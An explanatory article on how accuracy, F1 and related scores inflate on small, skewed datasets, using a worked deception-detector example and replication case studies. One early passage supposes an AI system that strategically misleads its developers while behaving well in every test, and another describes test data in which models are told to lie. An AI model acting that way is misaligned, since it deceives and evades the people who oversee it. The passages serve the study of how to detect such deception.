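# Inflated classifier scores on small, skewed datasets

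## What a classifier's score measures

A binary classifier is a rule that assigns each item to one of two classes. Examples include spam filters and medical models that sort ovarian tumours into benign and malignant. Researchers judge a classifier by running it on items whose class they already know and counting how often it is right. Readers tend to take the score as a measure of how well the classifier detects what it was built to find, such as spam or cancer. A score is inflated when it is higher than that ability warrants, which can happen even when the arithmetic is correct. Inflation happens most easily when the dataset is small, or when it is skewed, meaning that one class is much more common than the other.

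### Labels, training sets and test sets

An item's label is its true class, and somebody has to supply it. A pathologist can label a tumour, but lies told by AI systems are harder to label, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want a detector that can pick up deceptive intent before any bad behaviour appears, because an AI system that strategically misled its developers might behave well in every test. To check such a detector, they would need examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that the field lacks them. For instance, a language model that plays a liar on request may only be following instructions.

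Some researchers settle for the simpler label of "lie". One case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts that each contain a query and a language model's reply, labelled by whether the reply is a lie. In each query, a user asks whether a statement is true or false, and the model's standing instructions tell it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. About 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts each, give roughly 5,000 transcripts per model.

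A developer fits the classifier to some of the labelled items, the training set, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The score on those same items is no evidence of how well it will do on new ones. If every item is unique, a program can get a perfect score by storing the whole training set and looking up each answer, but as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* points out, it can then only guess on new items. Developers therefore hold out a test set, which they don't use in training, and report the score on that.

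What does the held-out score show? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat it as a measurement, and the thing measured is the expected error: how often the classifier would go wrong, on average, over an endless supply of fresh items from the same source. They give three conditions that together are enough to justify reading the test score this way:

- The test items are independent of the classifier, so nobody has trained on them.
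- They are independent draws from a single distribution.
- There are enough of them.

A classifier's score can support a claim about more data of the same kind. A claim about other datasets, or about deception in general, needs further evidence, because scores can differ a lot between datasets, even for a famous benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The old models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, even though the rebuild followed the original collection procedure, but their ranking held.

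### A detector and 200 transcripts

Suppose a team has built a detector of deceptive transcripts and tests it on 200 held-out items, of which 20 are deceptive and 180 honest. (The example is invented, and its labels are correct by stipulation.) Deceptive is the positive class, the one the detector is meant to flag. Prevalence is the share of test items that belong to the positive class, here 20 out of 200, or 0.10. The detector flags 16 of the deceptive transcripts and, wrongly, 18 of the honest ones. The confusion matrix sets out all four outcomes:

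| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| Honest | 18 false positives (FP) | 162 true negatives (TN) | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

Nearly every score in common use is a way of boiling these four counts down to one number.

| Score | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items classified correctly, (TP + TN) / total | 178/200 = 0.89 |
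| Sensitivity, or recall | share of positive items flagged, TP / (TP + FN) | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | share of negative items left unflagged, TN / (TN + FP) | 162/180 = 0.90 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are positive, TP / (TP + FP) | 16/34 = 0.47 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 32/54 = 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | 0.85 |
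| Informedness | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 |

In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculate these scores for a matrix with five times these counts and get the same values, because all of the scores are ratios.

So the same detector scores 0.89 or 0.47, depending on which column of the results table one reads. The lower figure, its precision, surprises people who have just read that the specificity is 0.90. But with 180 honest transcripts, that specificity means 18 false alarms, which outnumber the 16 correct detections. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) stresses that sensitivity is conditional on the true class, which nobody knows at the moment of use, while precision is conditional on the classifier's output, which is all the user has.

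F1 does not count true negatives, so its value depends on which class is treated as positive. If the team had called "honest" the positive class, the same predictions would have given an F1 of 324/346, or 0.94. Macro-F1 is the mean of the two classes' F1 values, here 0.76. Micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled counts for both classes, and when each item has exactly one label it equals accuracy, here 0.89. A paper that reports only "F1" could mean any of these three values or the F1 for the team's original positive class.

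*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes balanced accuracy as the chance that a classifier correctly labels an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. It also describes a betting game in which the average profit per item equals informedness. The classifier stakes one coin on each item, and a correct answer pays more the rarer the class. With fair odds, a correct call on a deceptive transcript returns 200/20 = 10 coins, and a correct call on an honest one returns 200/180, about 1.11. The detector collects 160 coins from the 16 deceptive transcripts it catches and 180 from the 162 honest ones it passes, for a total of 340. Subtracting the 200 coins staked leaves a profit of 140, or 0.70 per transcript.

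All of these scores are computed from a yes-or-no prediction for each item. Most classifiers produce a number, such as an estimated probability of deception, and someone chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript has a higher number than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. A value of 0.5 means that the numbers do not separate the classes, and 1 means that every deceptive transcript ranks above every honest one. The confusion matrix does not determine the AUROC, so the example's AUROC can't be calculated without the underlying numbers.

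AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so a model with a good AUROC can still lead to useless decisions. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from their tumour model by 100. The AUROC would not change, but a doctor following the model would now advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer.

### The rule that never flags anything

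A rule that ignores the transcript and always answers "honest" is right about all 180 honest transcripts and wrong about all 20 deceptive ones. Its accuracy is 0.90, slightly higher than the detector's 0.89.

By this measure, a team that had spent months on the detector would have done better to ship a single line of code that catches no deception at all. Counting errors makes it plain why: the empty rule makes 20 mistakes and the detector makes 22, since it trades 16 misses for 18 false alarms and accuracy counts both kinds alike. Baygin and colleagues write the general relation as a weighted mean:

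accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The detector's accuracy is therefore 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.89. Performance on honest transcripts counts nine times as much as performance on deceptive ones, only because the team collected nine times as many honest transcripts.

Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the spring of 1884 and reported success rates above 95 percent. Over the whole season, 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6 percent. Tornadoes occurred on 51 occasions, and Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have been correct 98.2 percent of the time by forecasting "no tornado" on every occasion.

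Finley did have some skill. That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, now called informedness. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made some fraction of the predictions and a random guesser made the rest, and asked what fraction would reproduce the observed table. Finley scores 0.523, the invented detector scores 0.70, and the rule that never flags scores zero. The detector's matrix is what one would expect if an infallible judge handled 70 percent of the transcripts and a guesser handled the rest, flagging a third of them at random.

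Gilbert's objection still applies to detectors of human lies. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to spot lies from text alone. Accuracy was the most commonly reported metric, available for 75.7 percent of the models. Pooling 3,653 of these models, they estimated an average accuracy of 83.6 percent on datasets where one class makes up 90 percent of the items. Naming the more common class every time would be 90 percent accurate. As with Finley, the models may still have learned something, but without the prevalence, a reader can infer almost nothing from an accuracy in the eighties about whether a model can detect lies.

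One response is to switch metrics. Balanced accuracy puts the detector (0.85) above the empty rule (0.50), and many authors recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between true and predicted labels, for the same purpose. But every metric has its own baseline score for rules that ignore the input, and skew is only one reason a score can mislead.

### What holding out data does not fix

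Three things inflate scores on small, skewed datasets. The first is class skew, which lets a classifier score well by predicting the common class most of the time. The second is small sample size, which means luck or a few test items that leaked into the training data can affect the score. With only 20 deceptive transcripts, classifying one more of them correctly raises sensitivity by 0.05. The third is a surface difference between the classes. If the deceptive transcripts are longer, for instance, a classifier can use length to separate the classes (a shortcut feature) without detecting deception.

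A held-out test guards against memorising, because a lookup table has no entries for new items. It is much weaker against other ways of scoring well without detecting deception, because the test set is usually a random slice of the same collection as the training set. If 90 percent of the collection is honest, about 90 percent of the slice will be too, so a rule that never flags anything will score about 0.90 without having memorised anything. Similarly, if deceptive transcripts are longer in the training set, they will be longer in the test set too, so a classifier that measures length will pass. Such a classifier can meet all three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions. Its score is then a sound estimate of how it would do on more transcripts from that collection, but it is not evidence that the classifier detects deception.

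Holding out data slightly worsens the problem of small sample size, since it leaves fewer items to test on. If a developer then uses the test result to design the next version, information about the test set leaks into that version. Dive into Deep Learning warns that when 20 classifiers are tried on one test set, it may be impossible to rule out that at least one got a misleading score.

The surface problem is clear in the dataset reused most often in Loconte and colleagues' literature review. About a quarter of the reports (74 of 289) used this collection, which combines genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A random split puts both kinds of writer in both the training and held-out parts. A classifier that has learned to tell travellers from crowd workers will therefore do well on the held-out part, and its score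 won't show whether it has learned anything about lying.

Testing on a separately collected dataset is a harder check, and researchers had applied it to only 23.96 percent of the models in the review. Predicted accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower on average than when testing inside one dataset. Some individual drops were far bigger. In earlier studies that Loconte and colleagues cite, models that could pick out deceptive opinions fell to chance level on deceptive statements about people's intentions.

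## What rules that ignore the input can score

A trivial baseline is a rule that ignores the input, such as never flagging a transcript. Researchers commonly use four: always choosing the most common class, always answering "positive", flipping a coin for each item, and guessing at random in proportion to the class frequencies. If 10 percent of items are positive, the proportional rule answers "positive" about 10 percent of the time. A classifier could match the scores of these baselines without having learned anything about individual items. The scores vary greatly with the prevalence of positives and the metric.

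### The arithmetic

A rule that does not look at the items cannot choose which ones to flag, only how many. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, therefore describe all such rules as one procedure: pick a share f of the test items at random and flag those. Write p for the prevalence. Always answering "positive" means f = 1, never doing so means f = 0, a coin flip means f = 1/2, and proportional guessing means f = p. A random pick contains positives at the same rate as the whole dataset, so on average the confusion matrix looks like this, with each cell as a share of all items:

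| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | fp | (1 − f)p |
| Negative | f(1 − p) | (1 − f)(1 − p) |

If a rule flags a fraction f of transcripts at random and a fraction p are deceptive, its expected accuracy is fp + (1 − f)(1 − p). A coin flip (f = 1/2) gives 1/2 at any prevalence. Proportional guessing (f = p) gives p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 for the 200 transcripts. It flags 20 of them, of which 2 are deceptive on average, and leaves 162 honest ones unflagged. Accuracy changes linearly with f, so always naming the more common class gives the highest accuracy, max(p, 1 − p).

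A rule that ignores the input and flags a fraction f of items has an F1 of 2fp / (f + p) on average, where p is the fraction of items that are positive. This is because the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged items plus the number of positive items. The score rises with f, so the best such rule is to flag everything, however rare the positive class is, which scores 2p / (1 + p).

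Sensitivity is f and specificity is 1 − f, so balanced accuracy is 1/2 for every rule of this kind. AUROC is 1/2 as well, because a constant rule ties on every pair of items and a random one ranks the positive item higher half the time. (The MCC averages 0 for the guessers and is undefined for a constant rule.)

| Rule and score | Formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest class, accuracy | max(p, 1 − p) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
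| Always positive, accuracy | p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Coin flip, accuracy | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proportional guessing, accuracy | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Always positive, F1 | 2p / (1 + p) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Coin flip, F1 | 2p / (1 + 2p) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Proportional guessing, F1 | p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Any of them, balanced accuracy | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
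| Any of them, AUROC | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When two thirds of the items are positive, flagging every item gives an F1 of 0.8. The detector of deceptive transcripts has an F1 of 0.94 if "honest" counts as the positive class, slightly below the 0.95 from labeling every transcript "honest".

*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no rule that ignores the input can score better on average than the best of these random picks, for any metric that does not depend on the order of the items. Choosing the best pick for accuracy requires knowing which class is more common in the test set.

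Trained models sometimes score lower than a rule that ignores the input. Van de Bijl and colleagues used a dataset of 303 patients from Cleveland, 139 of them with heart disease, where flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.629. They trained five standard algorithms with default settings on 90 percent of the patients and tested them on the rest. Two of the five, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training patients), scored lower than flagging everyone. With only about 30 test patients, this is weak evidence about the algorithms in general, but neither model's F1 justifies deploying it.

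### The thermal comfort models

Trivial baselines take almost no computation. Researchers still often overlook them, as BCGSC, a Canadian genome research centre, notes on a page introducing a *Nature Methods* column about baselines. A recent case from research on the indoor climate of buildings shows what leaving them out can hide.

In *Cohort comfort models*, Quintana, Schiavon and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict whether a person in a building would prefer cooler conditions, warmer conditions or no change. A model trained on one person's own answers needs dozens of them, so the team tried using data from similar people. They sorted existing participants into cohorts, trained a model on each cohort's answers and sensor readings, and assigned each new person to a cohort. Their "cold start" method assigned people using a one-off questionnaire on topics such as sex, personality and life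 satisfaction. Their "warm start" method needed at least one answer from the new person about how they felt at that moment.

The warm-start models were tested on 20 people in Singapore (the Dorn dataset) and 37 in a Californian office (the SMC dataset). They reached median micro-F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.63 on Dorn and 0.72 on SMC. The paper compared them with a general-purpose model trained on everybody, personal models trained on each participant, and a standard engineering formula for comfort, but not with a rule that ignores the input. It mentioned that the answers were unbalanced and that its procedure did not deal with the imbalance.

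The replication came in November 2026. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, a team that includes three of the original authors, went back to the 20 participants in Singapore. They also collected a new dataset, PersonAI, from 72 participants who answered questions on a smartwatch seven times a day for four weeks. (They could not get the Californian data.) They tested on one left-out person at a time, and alongside the cohort models they ran two kinds of trivial baseline:

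- The majority rule always gives the commonest answer in its training data. One version learns this from the person's own answers and another from other people's.
- The distribution guesser draws ten of the person's own answers and then guesses at random in those proportions.

They reported macro-F1 as well as micro-F1. With three classes, a constant rule has an F1 of zero on the two answers it never gives, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 1/3. Guessing uniformly among three equally common answers also scores 0.33. The medians for Dorn were:

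| Model or rule | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Majority rule, person's own answers | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Best warm-start cohort model | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Majority rule, other people's answers | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Distribution guesser | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Best cold-start cohort model | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| General-purpose model | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The published scores held up, and the warm-start models did slightly better than in 2022. But a rule that repeats each person's usual answer can score 0.70 without using temperature readings or a cohort. On PersonAI, the warm-start models scored 0.75 and 0.76 on micro-F1, compared with 0.75 for the majority rule. The cohort models there scored between 0.29 and 0.31 on macro-F1, and the majority rule scored 0.29.

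Quintana and colleagues measured their gains against the general-purpose model, which was a very weak baseline. It was right on 2,167 of the 4,620 answers in Dorn, or 46.9 percent. Answering "no change" every time would have been right on 2,620, or 56.7 percent. The model correctly identified 63.1 percent of the "no change" answers, 29.3 percent of the "prefer warmer" answers and 1.5 percent of the "prefer cooler" answers. Its mean recall across the three classes was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for any rule that ignores the input.

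One participant, dorn14, answered "no change" 225 times out of 231, "prefer cooler" four times and "prefer warmer" twice. The personal model for dorn14 was right 224 times, a micro-F1 of 97 percent, but it identified none of the "prefer cooler" or "prefer warmer" answers. Its macro-F1 works out to about 0.33. A rule that always answers "no change" would have been right 225 times, one more than the model.

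Participants with such lopsided answers also inflated the average gain from using cohorts. Hirsch and colleagues found that scores for a few people in Dorn rose by more than 500 percent over the general-purpose model, and in one case by about 3,500 percent, because the general-purpose model's scores for them were near zero. The median gain was about 8 percent on Dorn and close to zero on PersonAI.

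Quintana and colleagues also deliberately put each person in the worst-scoring cohort. The median micro-F1 of one warm-start method fell from 0.63 to 0.32 on Dorn and from 0.72 to 0.15 on SMC. The cohorts must therefore capture something about people, but it could be no more than each person's usual answer. If one cohort consists of people who mostly want to be cooler, a model trained on them will mostly predict "prefer cooler" and will do badly on somebody who is usually content. Hirsch and colleagues reproduced the gap on Dorn, at 0.69 against 0.26. The gap shrank to 0.31 against 0.18 on macro-F1, where predicting the usual answer adds little to the score.

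They list a number of faults in the original study:

- There was too little data. In Dorn, a participant's rarest answer came up about 34 times on average, and 3 of the 20 participants never gave one of the three answers at all.
- The team reported only micro-F1, without trivial baselines or confusion matrices.
- They averaged over 100 random splits of the participants, which hid how much a few lopsided people contributed.
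- They dwelt on the result that fitted their hypothesis. Of six questionnaire-based ways to form cohorts, only life satisfaction did better with the right cohort than with the wrong one, and even that helped four people and hurt six.
- Information leaked into the models: the code accidentally used the row number, which tracks the season, as an input, and the team tuned settings on the data they tested on.
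- Participants in each dataset lived through the same weather at the same time, so a model could succeed partly by picking up on shared conditions.

Personal models had the best macro-F1 in both datasets (0.51 and 0.41), so the sensor readings probably carry some information about the rarer answers. The replication therefore does not show that thermal preference is unpredictable. It also did not test the 0.72 on the Californian data. Hirsch and colleagues changed the splits, the tuning and the inputs at the same time, and they could not determine whether the stray row number had affected the published scores. They did not change the small samples or the shared weather.

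The paper's comparison with the baselines is also less clear-cut than its discussion suggests. It reports that the majority rule outperforms all the cohort models on Dorn, but the paper's medians show this only for the version that has seen the person's own answers, and only by 0.01. The version that relies on other people's answers scored 0.64, below the warm-start models. The macro-F1 column may not be on a single scale either. A constant rule that is right 70 percent of the time should have a macro-F1 of about 0.27 over three classes, but the table lists 0.33. That could happen if some test folds lacked a class and the average skipped it, which would inflate the scores of the personal models and baselines, including the distribution guesser's 0.39. The safer reading is that the cohort models did little better than a constant rule at telling the three answers apart, though the data are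 too limited to rule out that a larger study would find a larger advantage.

### Diagnosing hearts without looking at the scan

In the thermal comfort study, the baseline to beat was always predicting the most common class. When the metric is the F1 of a rare positive class, that rule scores zero, and the baseline to beat is always predicting positive. *CHD-Bench* (Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can diagnose congenital heart disease from 247 CT and MRI scans. The scans come from three collections and cover 38 types of defect. For each scan, a model marks every defect on the collection's list as present or absent. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis.

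A rule that ignores the scan and marks every defect as present in every patient gets a macro-F1 of 0.20, averaged over the three collections. Marking each defect at random, at the rate at which it occurs in the collection, gets 0.13. Most defects are rare, but the few common ones pull the always-present average up. Double-outlet right ventricle occurs in 43 of the 86 scans in one collection, so always marking it present gives an F1 of 0.67, while a defect with a single case among 86 scans gives 0.02. A rule that calls every heart normal would score zero on every defect, even though it would get nearly nine in ten of the individual yes-or-no decisions right in the largest collection.

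The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 0.56, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 0.49, all far above the trivial baselines. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 0.31, but the other three scored between 0.18 and 0.23, about the same as marking everything present. Four specialised medical models scored between 0.03 and 0.11, worse than random guessing. Without the trivial baselines, a reader could easily mistake a score of 0.23 on a hard medical task for a modest ability to diagnose.

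### Simple baseline strength

If a trivial rule gets 0.20, then only 0.36 of Gemini's 0.56 is improvement. In October 2026, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, proposed doing this subtraction before comparing a new deep-learning model with a simpler one. They call the resulting ratio simple baseline strength:

simple baseline strength = (simple model's score − trivial rule's score) / (published model's score − trivial rule's score)

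A strength of 0 means the simple model is no better than the trivial rule, and 1 means it matches the published model. One task is to predict how chemicals change gene activity, scored by the correlation between predicted and measured values. The published model scores 0.973 and a trivial rule scores 0.862. A simple model with a correlation of 0.95 would have 98 percent of the published score but a strength of only 0.79.

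The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote a baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks taken from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. It could not use pretrained models or a graphics processor, and its program had 30 minutes to run. The median strength was 95.5 percent and the mean 85.7 percent. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published model.

These baselines are "simple" only in a loose sense. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. For most tasks, Claude could also read the published score in the documentation, and Ellington and colleagues compared against that score instead of rerunning the published model. The result is decent evidence that models that need less compute can achieve much of the reported progress. It is not evidence that the published models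 learned nothing, because the simple models also use the input. Both could be relying on the same superficial cue, and checking for that requires a baseline given only surface features.

The ratio is also meaningful only if the published model beats the trivial rule. The deception detector has an accuracy of 0.89 and the trivial rule 0.90, so the denominator would be negative.

### Useful models that lose to a constant rule

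Van de Bijl and colleagues consider a trivial baseline the minimum requirement for any new model, even on metrics the model was not trained to maximise. The deception detector fails by that standard because never flagging anything is more accurate, yet a team that wants to catch deception is better off with the detector. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) makes the same objection to a rule that calls every patient healthy, which defeats the purpose of classifying patients however accurate it is.

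The objection is correct about the detector, and weighting the errors shows when it holds. Suppose a missed deception is c times as bad as a false alarm. The detector's 4 misses and 18 false alarms then give a weighted error of 4c + 18, compared with 20c for never flagging and 180 for flagging all 200 transcripts. The detector has the lowest weighted error of the three when c is between 1.125 (18/16) and 40.5 (162/4). Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which sets c at 1, just outside that range. A team that thinks a missed deception is twice as bad as an unnecessary review should use the detector.

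It also helps to compare the detector with a random rule that flags the same number of transcripts. Of the 34 transcripts the detector flags, 16 are deceptive. A random 34 would contain 3.4 deceptive ones on average, and the random rule's average accuracy would be 0.76.

A model can therefore score below a constant rule on accuracy and still have learned a good deal, but its developers need another metric to show it. The detector beats the constant rule on balanced accuracy. Some of the low scorers on CHD-Bench may also beat the trivial rules on another metric. On the largest collection, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B has a macro-F1 of 0.17, slightly below the 0.18 for marking everything present. But its average precision is 0.27 and its average recall is 0.17, while random marking at the true rates gets 0.12 on both, so Qwen is probably detecting something. There is no such evidence for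 the general-purpose comfort model, which falls below the trivial rules on both accuracy and mean recall on the pooled Dorn answers.

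## The Matthews correlation coefficient on one skewed dataset

When a detector has lower accuracy than a rule that always predicts the same class, its developers need a score that gives no credit for ignoring the input. Two options are balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC ranges from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to 1, when every prediction is right, and averages 0 for guessing. Matthews introduced it in biochemistry in 1975. As *SoftMCC* (2026) notes, it is the same as the phi coefficient that statisticians use for pairs of yes/no variables. Many machine-learning researchers now recommend it for skewed data.

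### From a correlation to four counts

The definition uses all four cells of the confusion matrix:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the 200 transcripts, the numerator is 16 × 162 − 18 × 4 = 2,520. The denominator is √(34 × 20 × 180 × 166), or about 4,508, so the detector has an MCC of 0.56.

The MCC is the Pearson correlation between two columns of 0s and 1s, with one row per transcript. The first column has a 1 if the transcript is deceptive and a 0 if it is honest. The second has a 1 if the detector flagged the transcript and a 0 if it didn't. The correlation is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations.

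For columns of 0s and 1s, the covariance is the share of rows with two 1s, minus the share that would have two 1s if the columns were unrelated. The detector correctly flags 16 transcripts out of 200, or 0.08. It flags 17 percent of all transcripts and 10 percent are deceptive, so unrelated flags would give 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017. The covariance is therefore 0.063. With N items in total, the general expression is:

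TP/N − (TP + FN)(TP + FP)/N² = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/N²

A column in which a share s of the entries are 1s has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)). This is 0.30 for the true labels and 0.376 for the flags, and 0.063 / (0.30 × 0.376) is 0.56 again. The four factors under the root are the counts that determine these standard deviations. TP + FN and TN + FP are the numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, which depend only on the test set. TP + FP and TN + FN are the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, which depend on the detector.

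Swapping the positive and negative classes only reorders the terms in the formula, so the MCC, unlike F1, stays the same. A detector can get a perfect MCC only if it flags exactly as many items as there are positives. A detector that flags 34 transcripts when only 20 are deceptive has at least 14 false alarms, so its MCC can't exceed 0.74 even if it catches all 20.

### Guessers and constant rules

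Suppose a rule flags 34 transcripts at random. The denominator is 4,508 whichever transcripts it picks, and only the number of true positives varies. That number averages 3.4, so the covariance averages exactly zero. The same reasoning works for any number of flags from 1 to 199, and Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, prove the result for any dataset containing both classes. A single random rule can still score above or below zero by luck. For example, one that catches 5 deceptive transcripts among its 34 flags scores 0.07.

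The rule that never flags anything has no true positives and no false positives, so the numerator and denominator of its MCC are both zero, and the MCC is undefined. An undefined value makes sense here because the rule's predictions are all 0s, and a column that does not vary cannot correlate with anything.

When a classifier flags none or all of the items, the MCC is 0/0, so giving it a value requires a convention. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) puts a small number ε in the empty cells and lets it shrink towards zero. The numerator shrinks in proportion to ε and the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio goes to 0. Gösgens and colleagues reach the same value by considering random guessing. They reason that if random rules average 0 however many items they flag, a rule that flags none or all of them should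 get 0 too.

If every test item belongs to one class and the classifier gives them all the same label, three of the four cells are empty. Both papers then set the MCC to 1 if the predictions are right and −1 if they are wrong.

Some papers also rescale the MCC to (MCC + 1)/2, as Chicco and Jurman do in their charts. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and the detector scores 0.78, so it helps to know which version a paper reports.

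### Chicco and Jurman's argument

Chicco and Jurman want all researchers who evaluate binary classifiers from a confusion matrix to use MCC instead of accuracy or F1. Their main example is an invented test set of 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. The classifier identifies 90 of the sick patients but also calls all 9 healthy people sick (TP 90, FN 1, TN 0, FP 9). Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 180/190, or 0.95. Its MCC is:

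(90 × 0 − 9 × 1) / √(99 × 91 × 9 × 1) = −9/285 = −0.03

The score is slightly negative because the classifier caught 90 sick patients, fewer than the 90.09 it would have caught on average by picking 99 of the 100 people at random.

Comparison with a trivial baseline shows how poor this classifier is just as well as MCC does. Labelling everyone sick gives an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 slightly above the classifier's. The classifier's balanced accuracy, 0.49, also shows the problem. Chicco and Jurman give six invented cases of this kind, and Gösgens and colleagues observe that all of them relate to one property, a constant score for guessing. Balanced accuracy also has that property, so the cases are a good argument against reporting accuracy or F1 alone, but they give no reason to choose MCC over balanced accuracy.

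Chicco and Jurman also tried five classifiers on gene activity data from 62 people, 40 of them with colon cancer. The k-nearest neighbours method had the best accuracy (0.80) and F1 (0.87), but it recognised only 52 percent of the healthy people. Gradient boosting recognised 69 percent of them and 85 percent of the patients, and it had the best MCC (0.55, against 0.48 for k-nearest neighbours). One of the support vector machines had an MCC of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.75, which is lower than the F1 of about 0.78 that would result from calling everyone ill. The metrics do disagree about which classifier is best, but each test set held only about 12 people, so the ranking is uncertain even after ten repeats.

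Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, argue that the MCC is high only if sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged items that really are negative) are all high. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, add that no other widely used score computed from the confusion matrix has this property. For the deception detector, these four rates are 0.80, 0.90, 0.47 and 0.98. Balanced accuracy averages only the first two, so it is 0.85 even though more than half of the flags are wrong.

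The claim follows from an identity that Chicco and colleagues derive. Markedness is precision plus negative predictive value minus one, the counterpart of informedness, and

MCC² = informedness × markedness

The product of the detector's informedness and markedness is 0.70 × 0.446 = 0.31, which is the square of its MCC, 0.56. Neither informedness nor markedness can exceed 1, so when the MCC is positive, both must be at least MCC². The four basic rates must also be at least MCC², so an MCC of 0.9 means that every rate is at least 0.81.

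The guarantee weakens quickly as the MCC falls. An MCC of 0.7 guarantees only that each of the four rates is at least 0.49, and on skewed data a classifier can come close to that minimum. A reader also can't tell from a middling MCC which rate is the weak one. Because all four rates come from the same test set, even a very high MCC can't rule out that a detector is relying on a shortcut such as transcript length.

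### Costs and lopsided predictions

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, thinks MCC is the wrong tool and recommends expected cost instead. Expected cost is the weighted count of misses and false alarms, averaged over all test items. The detector beat the constant rules on this weighted count. Dividing a classifier's expected cost by that of the best constant rule gives a normalised version, where a value above 1 means the classifier is worse than that rule.

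If a missed deception is twice as bad as a false alarm, the detector's normalised cost is 26/40, or 0.65. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 22/20, or 1.1. Balanced accuracy also weights the two errors, and on these transcripts a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm because honest transcripts are nine times as common as deceptive ones.

Ferrer's specific complaint about MCC comes from writing it in terms of informedness:

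MCC = informedness × √(p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)))

Here p is the prevalence and f is the share of items that the classifier flags. The detector's MCC is 0.70 × √(0.09/0.141) = 0.56. MCCs from test sets with different prevalences are hard to compare. On a single test set, prevalence is the same for every classifier, but the flagged share can vary. Since f(1 − f) is largest when a classifier flags half the items, more lopsided predictions give an MCC further from zero at the same informedness. Ferrer sees no merit in this, because giving one answer more often is neither good nor bad in itself. Opitz raises the same objection and adds that the effect persists after reweighting the data so that all classes are equally common.

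Three of Ferrer's examples, on a test set with 100 positive and 900 negative items, show how large the effect can be:

| Missed positives | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

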